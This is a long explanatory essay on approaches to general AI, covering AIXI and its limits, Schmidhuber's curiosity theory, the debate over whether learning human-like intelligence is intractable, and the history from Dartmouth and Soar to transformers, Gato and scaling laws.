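Deutsch objected that Bayesian updating can't work on a hypothesis nobody has thought of, because it has no probability to update. AIXI avoids this problem by giving every program some weight from the start, however small, so any computable hypothesis is already included. But nobody could ever work through all of those programs.

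### Why nobody can run it

Calculating W requires knowing which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. A computer could run more and more programs in parallel and raise its estimate of W whenever one produced the right output, but it would never know how much weight was still missing. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that even a computation that runs for ever and keeps correcting itself is not guaranteed to settle on AIXI's exact choices. It can, however, settle on choices whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best.

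In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), Hutter offered a version that a computer could run in principle. It outperforms any agent limited to time t and space l, but it takes on the order of t × 2^l steps to choose an action. If l is only 100 bits, enough for about a dozen letters of text, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰. Even with t equal to 1, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for each action.

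A usable approximation of AIXI had to leave out most of the programs AIXI considers. Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first computationally feasible one in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that it replaces each of AIXI's impossible steps with one that a computer can carry out. It predicts using context tree weighting, which averages over all models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. With a limit of five bits there are 458,330 such models, yet a new bit changes only six entries in a tree-shaped table. It plans using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more of the sample on actions that have gone well.

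Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results in several environments that were partly hidden from the agent and partly random. The games in this line of work included noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only part of the maze. Without being told the rules, the agent learned to play the smallest games at or near the best possible level, but it was still well short of that in Pac-Man. A chess engine cannot do anything like this, because its programmers wrote the rules of chess into it. But the agent's generality was also limited, because none of its models could represent a pattern that depended on something further back than its memory of recent bits.

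### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward in every computable environment, with simpler environments given more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* says that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by this definition. This is unsurprising, because AIXI chooses its actions to maximise almost exactly that measure.

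The weights also depend on the programming language. A hypothesis that takes 3 bits to write in one language may take 300 in another. Someone who only wants to predict a sequence can largely ignore this, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, and enough data will outweigh the difference. But an agent gets only the data its own actions bring in, so a bad choice of language can mislead it forever.

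A hypothetical agent has two levers. The left one always gives half a point, and the right one would always give a full point. In the agent's language, the shortest programs describe a world in which touching the right lever stops all rewards for good, and these programs have nine-tenths of the weight. The expected reward from the right lever is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 a turn, against 0.5 from the left, so the agent pulls the left lever every time. Because it never tries the right lever, it never sees anything that contradicts the short programs, and their weight never falls.

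Leike and Hutter published the general result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three that would ruin AIXI or its computable version:

- A *dogmatic prior* works like the one in the lever example. It can make AIXI stick to any computable way of behaving, however foolish, so long as the expected reward does not fall too close to zero.
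- An *indifference prior* uses a language in which each program begins with a hidden string that may reverse the agent's actions. The agent has to allow for every such string, so each action looks exactly as good as its opposite. If the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, all ways of behaving come out equal.
- A *Gödel prior* stops the time-limited version from acting at all.

Leike and Hutter also showed that one of the optimality properties proven for AIXI is trivial. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every other agent is Pareto optimal too, including one that never moves, because for any way of behaving, some computable environment rewards it and punishes everything else.

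*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as a remedy that adds exploration. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. In the lever example, the agent would try the right-hand lever on about one in ten of these picks and soon discover its mistake. But it would also try the lever in a world where the short programs were right and the lever ended all rewards. No rule for exploring is best in both worlds, so an agent can be optimal only relative to a chosen prior.

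### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI is an unusually exact specification of general AI, so it is false that nobody has ever said what such a machine would do. It doesn't give an engineer a plan, because the formula covers all programs and the engineer needs a way to find a few good ones quickly. Popper's account of conjecture also lacks such a method. The approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues is a concrete proposal, but they made it feasible by removing most of the generality.

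AIXI also depends on rewards supplied from outside. It maximises whatever reward it receives and cannot assess whether that reward measures anything worthwhile, and later plans based on reinforcement learning have the same gap. Deutsch imagines a chess player who gets bored with winning and invents another game. By AIXI's standard, that player would be malfunctioning unless someone rewarded invention.

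Another difficulty is that none of AIXI's hypotheses can exactly describe another AIXI agent, because every hypothesis is a computable environment and AIXI itself is not computable. This is an awkward omission in a theory of general intelligence, since people spend much of their lives working out what others as clever as themselves will do.

### Schmidhuber's theory of creativity

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Swiss laboratory where Hutter developed AIXI, has a theory of where rewards could come from when nobody supplies them. He began publishing on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber applied one principle to science, art, music and jokes: an agent should reward itself for finding a shorter way to describe its own experience. The reward is

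reward = C(p, h) − C(p′, h)

where h is the history of everything the agent has observed and done, p is its old method of compressing that history, p′ is its new one, and C is the number of bits needed to store the history with a given method. If the agent finds a way to re-encode the same history in 900 bits instead of 1,000, it earns 100.

C has to include the length of the method. Otherwise the agent could copy the entire history into its new method and count the compressed history as zero bits. If the agent notices that one light always flashes just after another, for example, it might replace a separate 120-bit record of the second light with a 20-bit rule, saving 100 bits.

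Schmidhuber's rule rewards an agent for learning to describe its observations more briefly. The agent gets no reward for pure noise, which no method can shorten, and almost none for a blank wall, which a few bits already describe completely. Even a fascinating regularity stops producing reward once the agent has found it. The rule avoids a well-known trap in which an agent rewarded for surprise can watch television static for ever, because every frame is surprising.

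A complete agent has two parts. One looks for better ways to compress the history. The other uses reinforcement learning to choose actions that should produce data with undiscovered regularities, so the agent designs its own experiments. The agent has to guess where those regularities are, and the formula alone doesn't help with that. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) addresses this problem by treating how interesting something is as a clue to how much compression progress it will allow later.

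Schmidhuber's theory has the form Deutsch asks for. It identifies a property, explains why an agent with that property would explore and invent, and is exact enough to program. Like a proof checker, it provides a fixed test that can reward a discovery nobody foresaw. The agent also chooses its own problems, as Deutsch requires, although always for the same underlying reason.

The test may still reward something other than explanation. In the nineteenth century, harbour authorities predicted tides by adding together a set of regular waves fitted to past records. A few dozen numbers could replace years of measurements, which is excellent compression. But unlike Newton's theory of gravity, those numbers don't explain why there are tides, or what would happen to them if the Moon were twice as far away.

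Schmidhuber has a reasonable answer. An agent whose history also included falling apples and the paths of the planets would save far more bits with Newton's law than with a separate set of fitted waves for each. So the broader an agent's experience, the more its best compression should look like an explanation. That seems right for physics, but it is less clear for Deutsch's calendar, because a compressor would predict the change from "19" to "20" only if its history also contained enough about how people count.

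The theory also doesn't explain how to find the better method p′. The agent gets a reward only after it has made a discovery. For this reason, I doubt Deutsch would accept the theory as the missing one.

### The argument that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

AIXI needs so much computation because it searches through programs one after another. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that even a cleverer search, which might need much less computation, would still take too long. Like Deutsch, they accept that some program could do what a human mind does, but they claim that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

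They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and her data contain no errors. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

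Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B(s) is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the number of bits that describe a situation. The fraction is the score from guessing at random. If there are four possible behaviours and one is human-like, guessing scores 25%, and Dr. Ingenia only needs to beat that by a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must also be above a limit of this kind.

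The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. The reduction goes like this:

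1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human-like behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Give the pairs to Dr. Ingenia's learning method and test the program it returns on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

Suppose the learning method reliably gets 60% right whenever there is something to learn. On 1,000 fresh pairs it would score about 600, whereas a coin toss would score about 500 and rarely more than 550, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, meaning every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's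 learning method cannot exist.

This conclusion assumes that no fast algorithm, even one that uses random numbers and occasionally makes mistakes, can solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys". They also apply the result to components. If engineers could model each ability separately and join the models together, all in a reasonable time, they could build the whole in a reasonable time, which the theorem rules out. So even if they built the parts, joining them would take too long. This is the nearest thing to a mathematical proof of the critics' claim that combining components cannot produce generality.

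### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto thinks the proof is about the wrong problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that D stands for two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction needs this freedom because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might still fail on those pairs, and then the reduction would not work.

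The proof shows that no efficient method can learn *every* distribution of this kind. Computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn from examples. A good cryptographic code, for instance, turns messages into output that looks random to anyone without the key.

To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, although neural networks have been doing so since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

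He compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. In the problem called SAT, the solver must find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in NP, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition involves only two variables. The general difficulty of SAT therefore doesn't show that a particular puzzle is hard. Similarly, human behaviour may have a structure that makes it learnable. Convolutional neural networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images.

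Van Rooij and colleagues stress that human abilities are open-ended, but this doesn't imply that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. An ability can cover infinitely many cases and still follow a simple rule. For example, there are infinitely many pairs of numbers a person could add, yet a few lines of code can add any of them.

A better defence would be that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including an unbreakable code. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If a secret key is missing from the data, the task is impossible but uninteresting, since nobody expects a general AI to guess the key.

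The theorem's low bar is also a problem for van Rooij and colleagues. Dr. Ingenia fails only if she cannot do even slightly better than chance, but language models answer ordinary questions in a human-like way far more often than random strings of letters would. They could correctly reply that the theorem describes what happens as situations become more and more complex, so success at present sizes proves nothing. But the theorem also doesn't specify the size at which the difficulty begins, which might be far beyond any situation a person has ever faced.

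Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not shown that human behaviour *is* learnable. His objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. Repairing the proof would require describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that this particular distribution is hard to learn. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy finds that arguments of this type are still far from proof, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough to supply such a description. The argument about joining components depends on the same theorem, so it has the same gap.

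The later paper adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the usual assumptions about hard problems are false or something exponentially unlikely happened. The argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution only had to produce some kind of mind, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce an existing one by matching a given set of examples.

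Children are a better counterexample. A child sees what people do in a limited number of situations and comes to behave in a human-like way, which is close to the task that is intractable according to the theorem. A child starts with a human brain, which already favours the right answers, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same head start. The theorem doesn't cover whether engineers can find a suitable head start.

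### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a standard assumption about hard problems. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, no algorithm could do fundamentally better, meaning that the exponent would always grow in proportion to n.

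The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) announced on his blog that an OpenAI model had found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). An internal Claude model found another algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents it with a proof formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Both results show that ETH is false.

They don't affect the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, because Hirahara's result that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard doesn't use ETH. For the theorem to lose its support in the same way, someone would need a *polynomial* algorithm for an NP-hard problem, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The new running time is much longer than that. With a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so the formula divides a very large exponent by less than four.

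The refutation does weaken one reading of the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that learning would take astronomical resources and that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. NP-hardness alone never guaranteed that learning takes exponential time, and adding ETH no longer provides that guarantee. The refutation weakens some other results about learning more. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which appeared three months before the refutation, concerns circuits built from AND and OR gates without NOT gates. Its hardness result assumed ETH, so it no longer shows that learning these circuits is hard.

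None of this makes learning any faster in practice. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every combination only when there are at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.

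## How work on separate abilities fed into general systems, 1955 to 2022

AI research began with a list of subproblems. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, listed seven: automatic computers, language, networks of artificial neurons, the size of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and "randomness and creativity". The plan was for ten people to spend two months on the subject.

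The three-sentence entry on creativity in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal suggests that creative thinking is competent thinking with some randomness added, and that intuition has to guide the randomness. The proposers called this conjecture "clearly incomplete", and they were right, because guiding the randomness is the hard part. The founders of AI included creativity in their plans but didn't hold up work on the other topics until they had a better conjecture.

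In *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a practical reason why the field then split up. A vision researcher in the early 1960s had to take a photograph on film, print it, fix the print to a rotating drum and measure its brightness with a single sensor. So most people chose problems that needed little sensing or movement, such as games, algebra and logic. In 1963 Larry Roberts at MIT showed that a program could find the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. Other researchers concluded that they could skip perception and study planning or language by giving their programs a ready-made description of some blocks. This "blocks world" was the field's main test bed for decades.

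Specialists in vision, planning, language and many other areas founded their own journals and conferences, until nobody could keep up with the whole field. Critics complain that AI researchers work only on subproblems. That largely describes their daily work, but Brooks insists that they all still ultimately wanted general intelligence.

### Newell's complaint

In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), Allen Newell worried that experimental psychology could go on answering small questions for ever without the answers adding up. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they had asked about them, such as nature or nurture. The questions never seemed to get settled, and he doubted that thirty more years of equally good papers would settle them. He was more optimistic about AI, which he thought had "the ingredients of accumulation"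 because people kept producing programs that did everything the previous ones did and more.

Newell thought psychologists were neglecting the control structure, which determines what mental operation happens next. A typical study isolated one or two mechanisms and didn't specify the control structure, so a critic could always suggest another way the subject might have done the task. To fix this, he proposed that psychologists build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, direct many studies at one complex task such as chess, or write a single program that did many tasks.

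He did not object to small studies designed to fit together. He praised Donald Dansereau, who wanted to explain how people do multiplications like 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau measured the time for each memory transfer and each operation in separate experiments, then used those times in one model of the whole process.

### Soar

Newell spent much of his later career on the idea of a single program for many tasks. This led him to Soar, which he worked on until his death in 1992 (Mind Hacks, *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win*, 2015). *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) presented it as an architecture for a system that could work on the full range of cognitive tasks and learn about all of them.

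*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how the present version of Soar works. A working memory holds the current situation and goals. A long-term memory holds if-then rules, and all the rules whose conditions match the working memory fire at the same time. Some rules propose actions and others rank them. A fixed procedure then chooses an action, and other rules carry it out.

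Suppose a robot in a hallway has to reach the kitchen, and its rules suggest three doors but don't rank them. Laird calls this an impasse. Soar then treats the choice of door as a subproblem and applies the same machinery to it. The robot might simulate going through each door and find that the left one leads to the kitchen. Soar traces which facts about the original situation this answer depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule, which prefers the left door when the robot is in this hallway and has to reach the kitchen. The next time, this rule prevents the impasse. This form of learning, called chunking, works on any task that Soar can reason about.

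By 1987 Laird and colleagues had run Soar on about a dozen standard puzzles and on part of an industrial program with 3,300 rules for configuring computers. Later versions controlled more than twenty kinds of real robot. The largest Soar system, with over 8,000 rules, flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises. Another, Rosie, learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in simple English, including what "captured" meant in each game.

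Laird checked Soar against fifteen capabilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs. He marked eight "yes", five "partial" and two, a sense of self and common sense, "no". He added that a stricter marker would change many of the yeses to partials, and that after forty years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". For him, the biggest gap is the lack of an agent that can get started on its own. Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance.

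Laird doesn't include creativity among the fifteen, but he mentions it afterwards, along with analogy. His working assumption is that creativity will come from what an agent knows and needs no special machinery. Deutsch would call that assumption the central mistake. Results from Soar can't show who is right, because no Soar agent has had anything like the knowledge of an ordinary adult.

Soar is a fully concrete proposal, since people built it and found out where it fell short. It is also the best early test of whether an explicit control structure can join many mechanisms into a general mind, and no general mind resulted. But Laird can't tell whether Soar lacks common sense because of its architecture or because it was given too little knowledge. Engineers are now reusing the design with a far better supply of knowledge. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) and *From Cognitive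 Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) both connect mechanisms from Soar with software built around language models.

### Brooks and the wrong places to cut

In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks argued that most AI researchers had divided the mind wrongly, into perception, reasoning and action. In that design, a vision module turns the scene into a list of objects and their properties, a reasoning module uses the list to make a plan, and a motor module carries it out. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list. A chair may matter because a person can sit on it, or because a hungry person can stand on it to reach some bananas. Brooks argued that picking out what matters is the essence of intelligence and the hard part, and that researchers were doing it themselves before the program ran.

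He divided his robots by activity instead. The first layer connected sensors to motors and kept the robot from bumping into things. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for places it could see in the distance. After adding each layer, he had a complete robot he could test in a real room. He compared his colleagues to flight researchers of the 1890s who get a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747 and go home to copy the seats and windows.

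Brooks's alternative also stalled. He admitted in 2018 that two fields he had helped found, artificial life and the simulation of animal behaviour, had not reached their early goals. Nobody could even simulate most of the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons.

His objection has been more successful than his robots. It doesn't apply to a network that learns the whole path from sensors to actions, because nobody writes the list in the middle. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recalls training such a network on the video game Pong. It received about 20,000 pixels and no information about where the ball was. For months it lost every game 21–0. Then it won a point, and before long it was winning games, although Pong is clearly a subproblem itself.

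### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that success at a task like Pong need not bring anyone closer to general AI. The first-step fallacy, as he called it, is to assume that a continuous path leads from a first program to human intelligence, so that any improvement is progress along it. He credited the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the fallacy. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

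The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the same mistake first among four fallacies in her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think". Her examples were three systems that people had hailed as steps towards general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Like Dreyfus, she thought common sense was the obstacle to getting from such systems to general AI.

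Chess is the clearest case in their favour. In 1979, as Roitblat points out, Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would take general intelligence. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching a tree of moves. Hassabis, a student at the time, was more impressed by Kasparov, who could also speak five languages and drive a car. Deep Blue's method, which combined brute-force search with hand-written rules for judging positions, didn't work even for Go.

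AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was just as narrow in what it could do, but its makers had chosen its method hoping it would work on other problems. It learned which moves looked promising and used that to guide its search. Hassabis says his team began AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as soon as they got back from the match, and applied some of the same approaches. So two equally narrow programs can differ greatly in how much of them other people can reuse.

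GPT-3 was a better first step than Mitchell's other two examples, because later, broader models used much of its recipe at a larger scale and with further training. This is consistent with Dreyfus and Mitchell's point that success on a narrow task doesn't show that anyone is on the path to general AI. But it refutes the idea that the fallacy proves narrow work leads nowhere. Unlike the monkey climbing the tree, the people who improved gunpowder rockets were arguably on the way to the Moon.

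### How vision, speech and translation came to share a method

Until about 2010, an expert in computer vision would have understood little of the code in a speech recogniser. Vision researchers designed detectors for edges, corners and textures by hand, and fed the results to a separate program that classified the images. A speech recogniser had a statistical model of sounds, a dictionary of pronunciations and a model of which words were likely to follow one another. Translation programs used hand-written grammar rules or, later, large tables of matching phrases.

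Neural networks replaced these designs one field at a time. In 2012 four research groups jointly reported that deep networks recognised speech sounds better than the older statistical models. In the same year, a network from the University of Toronto won a contest to label photographs from ImageNet. Its five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Google Translate began switching to neural networks in 2016. The fields now shared a way of learning but still used different kinds of network, generally convolutional ones for images and recurrent ones, which read one item at a time, for language.

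In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, a new network for translation. It works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. In each layer, every token gathers information from the others by a process called attention:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

The network computes three lists of d numbers for each token, called q, k and v. Roughly, q describes the kind of information relevant to the token, k describes the kind the token can supply, and v is the information it passes on. The weight wᵢⱼ is large when token i's q matches token j's k.

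In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", suppose the value of q · k / √d for "it" is 2 with "trophy" and 0 with "suitcase". If we ignore the other words, the weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 1/(e² + 1) = 0.12, so most of the information passed to "it" comes from "trophy". The network learns to produce q, k and v during training.

The transformer's formula can be applied to data other than words. In 2020 another Google team cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, treated each square as a token, and found that a transformer with enough training data could match the best convolutional networks. Whisper, the speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, is also a transformer.

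*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) mentions an old argument from neuroscience that one method might work for everything. Vernon Mountcastle observed in 1978 that columns of neurons in the cortex behave similarly whether they deal with vision, hearing or movement. Blind people have also learned to use a camera that conveys its picture through touch on the skin. These facts make a shared method plausible, but they don't show that the brain uses a transformer. A shared architecture also doesn't by itself combine abilities in one system, since a company can train three separate transformers that have no access to what the others learned.

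### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a general lesson from this history. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods then overtake these programs by using more computing power. He named search and learning as two such methods and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the researchers whose methods are overtaken usually understand the subject better.

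The Dartmouth proposers, by contrast, had written that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines, "not lack of machine capacity." In Sutton's view, many of the programs they hoped for became possible only when machines became much more powerful.

Brooks replied within days in a post called "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different parts of the work. The designers of convolutional networks, for example, built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. People also choose the architecture and collect the data. Brooks added that the growth of computing power was slowing and its energy costs were rising.

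AlphaFold gives the critics some support, because it suggests that knowledge of the subject can still help when data are scarce. Hassabis says the main database held only about 150,000 known protein structures, which is very little for machine learning, and that most people thought it would take another ten or twenty years to collect enough. His team succeeded by using "every technique we knew", and he describes the result as a specialised hybrid.

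Sutton is right about which part of the old work survived, though. The tools that specialists built to do well on their own benchmarks lasted, while their theories of their subjects mostly didn't. Almost nobody now uses the hand-designed edge detectors or the tables of phrases, but the transformer came out of work on translation, and so did attention, which three researchers added to a translation network in 2014. The transformer's residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer and make deep networks easier to train, came from a 2015 paper on image recognition.

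### Gato

In May 2022, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind described Gato, which combined more abilities than earlier systems by using one set of weights for 604 tasks. The same network could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

The trick was to turn everything into tokens. Gato had 32,000 tokens for fragments of words. A button press became a whole number below 1,024. For a continuous quantity, such as the force at a robot's joint, the designers squeezed the value into the range from −1 to 1, divided the range into 1,024 steps and gave each step a token of its own. Images became squares of 16 by 16 pixels. An episode of a game was then one long sequence of observations and actions, and a transformer learned to continue it. The training error was

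L = −Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is the token at position l, and mₗ is 1 if that token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. This is a language model's error, except that Gato didn't have to predict what it would see, only what to write or do.

The researchers usually started a control task by showing Gato part of a successful demonstration. Gato then produced one action at a time, as a language model produces words. The researchers limited the network to about 1.2 billion weights so that it could control a robot in real time.

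Gato scored more than halfway between random play and an expert program on over 450 of its 604 tasks. It did at least as well as an average person on 23 Atari games, and it stacked blocks with shapes not in its training data about as well as a system trained only for that task. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

| Test | Gato | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games at or above the average human score | 23 | 44 for a network of the same size trained only on Atari |
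| Stacking unseen shapes, hardest reported group | 24.5% | 23% for a specialist |
| Stacking blue on green after 500 demonstrations | 60% | 0.5% for a network trained from scratch |

The last row is the best evidence that breadth of training helped. All Gato's earlier stacking data showed a robot putting red on blue. After training on under three hours of human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same blue-on-green data managed one stack in 200 attempts.

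Other tests of transfer were less encouraging. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks, pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the remaining data, and then trained each version on the held-back tasks. Pretraining on all the remaining data worked best for balancing a pole and for an assembly task. For a fruit-gathering game, pretraining on data from similar games was enough, and adding the rest brought no visible improvement. For Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any of the pretrained versions. Pretraining on images and text alone made the assembly task harder to learn.

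Gato also couldn't learn a new task from a demonstration alone. Its memory held 1,024 tokens, too few for a useful demonstration of an unfamiliar task, so the researchers had to retrain it for each new one. Gato had a broad range of abilities but wasn't very intelligent by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency. *RoboCat* (2023) followed much the same training procedure and could learn a new task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, then generate more training data for itself, but it controlled only robot arms.

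Gato drew directly on research into separate abilities. Its control data came mostly from specialist programs that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, one environment at a time. Gato learned to imitate these programs, though most of them remained better than Gato at their own tasks. The programs themselves were never joined together, and Gato no longer needed them once training was over.

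### What kind of subproblem work paid off

For decades, language models were components of other systems. A speech recogniser that couldn't distinguish "recognise speech" from "wreck a nice beach" by sound used a language model to choose the likelier phrase. Few people working on language models in 1990 would have called them a plan for general AI, yet GPT-3 was trained to do the same job, predicting words, with a transformer and far more text.

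The success of language models surprised even people who had devoted their careers to general AI. DeepMind had planned to get there through games and reinforcement learning. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the effectiveness of transformers for language was "probably the only surprise" on the scientific side in fifteen years. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world or a simulation of it. His explanation in hindsight is that language contains more information about the world than linguists thought, and that people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their own experience.

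If Hassabis couldn't tell which subproblem would matter, then nobody at DeepMind "knew how" to build general AI in the sense of having a plan that events later confirmed. But a critic who dismissed language modelling as one more narrow task would also have been wrong. In 2018, a year after the transformer appeared, Brooks told journalists that AI was "not at any sudden inflection point". He was right, however, that the groups calling their work AGI were not the ones to watch. The decisive methods came from large, ordinary specialities like vision and translation.

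The evidence from this period supports fairly well the claim that combining components doesn't yield generality, though people often state it too broadly. Up to 2022, the gains in breadth came mainly from training single networks on more kinds of data. Soar, the most serious attempt to assemble a mind from distinct mechanisms, continued to depend on people to teach it. But this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because people had to write most of Soar's knowledge by hand or teach it step by step, while GPT-3 learned from much of the internet.

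DeepMind's Flamingo, introduced in April 2022, is a better comparison. Its engineers took a vision network and a language model that had been trained separately, left both unchanged, and trained only new layers to connect them. Given up to 32 examples of a task, Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 tests involving pictures and video. Brooks had objected to modules that communicate through a list somebody wrote in advance, but in Flamingo, training determined what information passed from the vision network to the language model.

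## Published plans for building general AI

Published plans for general AI differ mainly in how much they leave to training. The largest companies expect one big network to acquire most abilities, while Yann LeCun proposes six modules that work together. Ben Goertzel and Eric Drexler would connect many different programs. All of these plans have gaps, which their authors usually admit.

### Scaling language models, then automating AI research

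Most of the money is going into a plan to make language models larger, train them by reinforcement learning on more kinds of task, give them tools, and then have them do AI research. No company has published every detail, but outsiders have built working versions of the first half.

Pretraining comes with a formula. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this curve to their errors:

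L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the average error per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of about 1.94. Ten times as many weights and tokens would take about a hundred times as much computing and lower the error to about 1.81. This would raise the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token from about 14% to 16%.

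In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that companies love this recipe because they know that more data and computing will get them something, whereas research may get them nothing. But the formula predicts only the model's error, not how low that error must be before the model can learn a trade.

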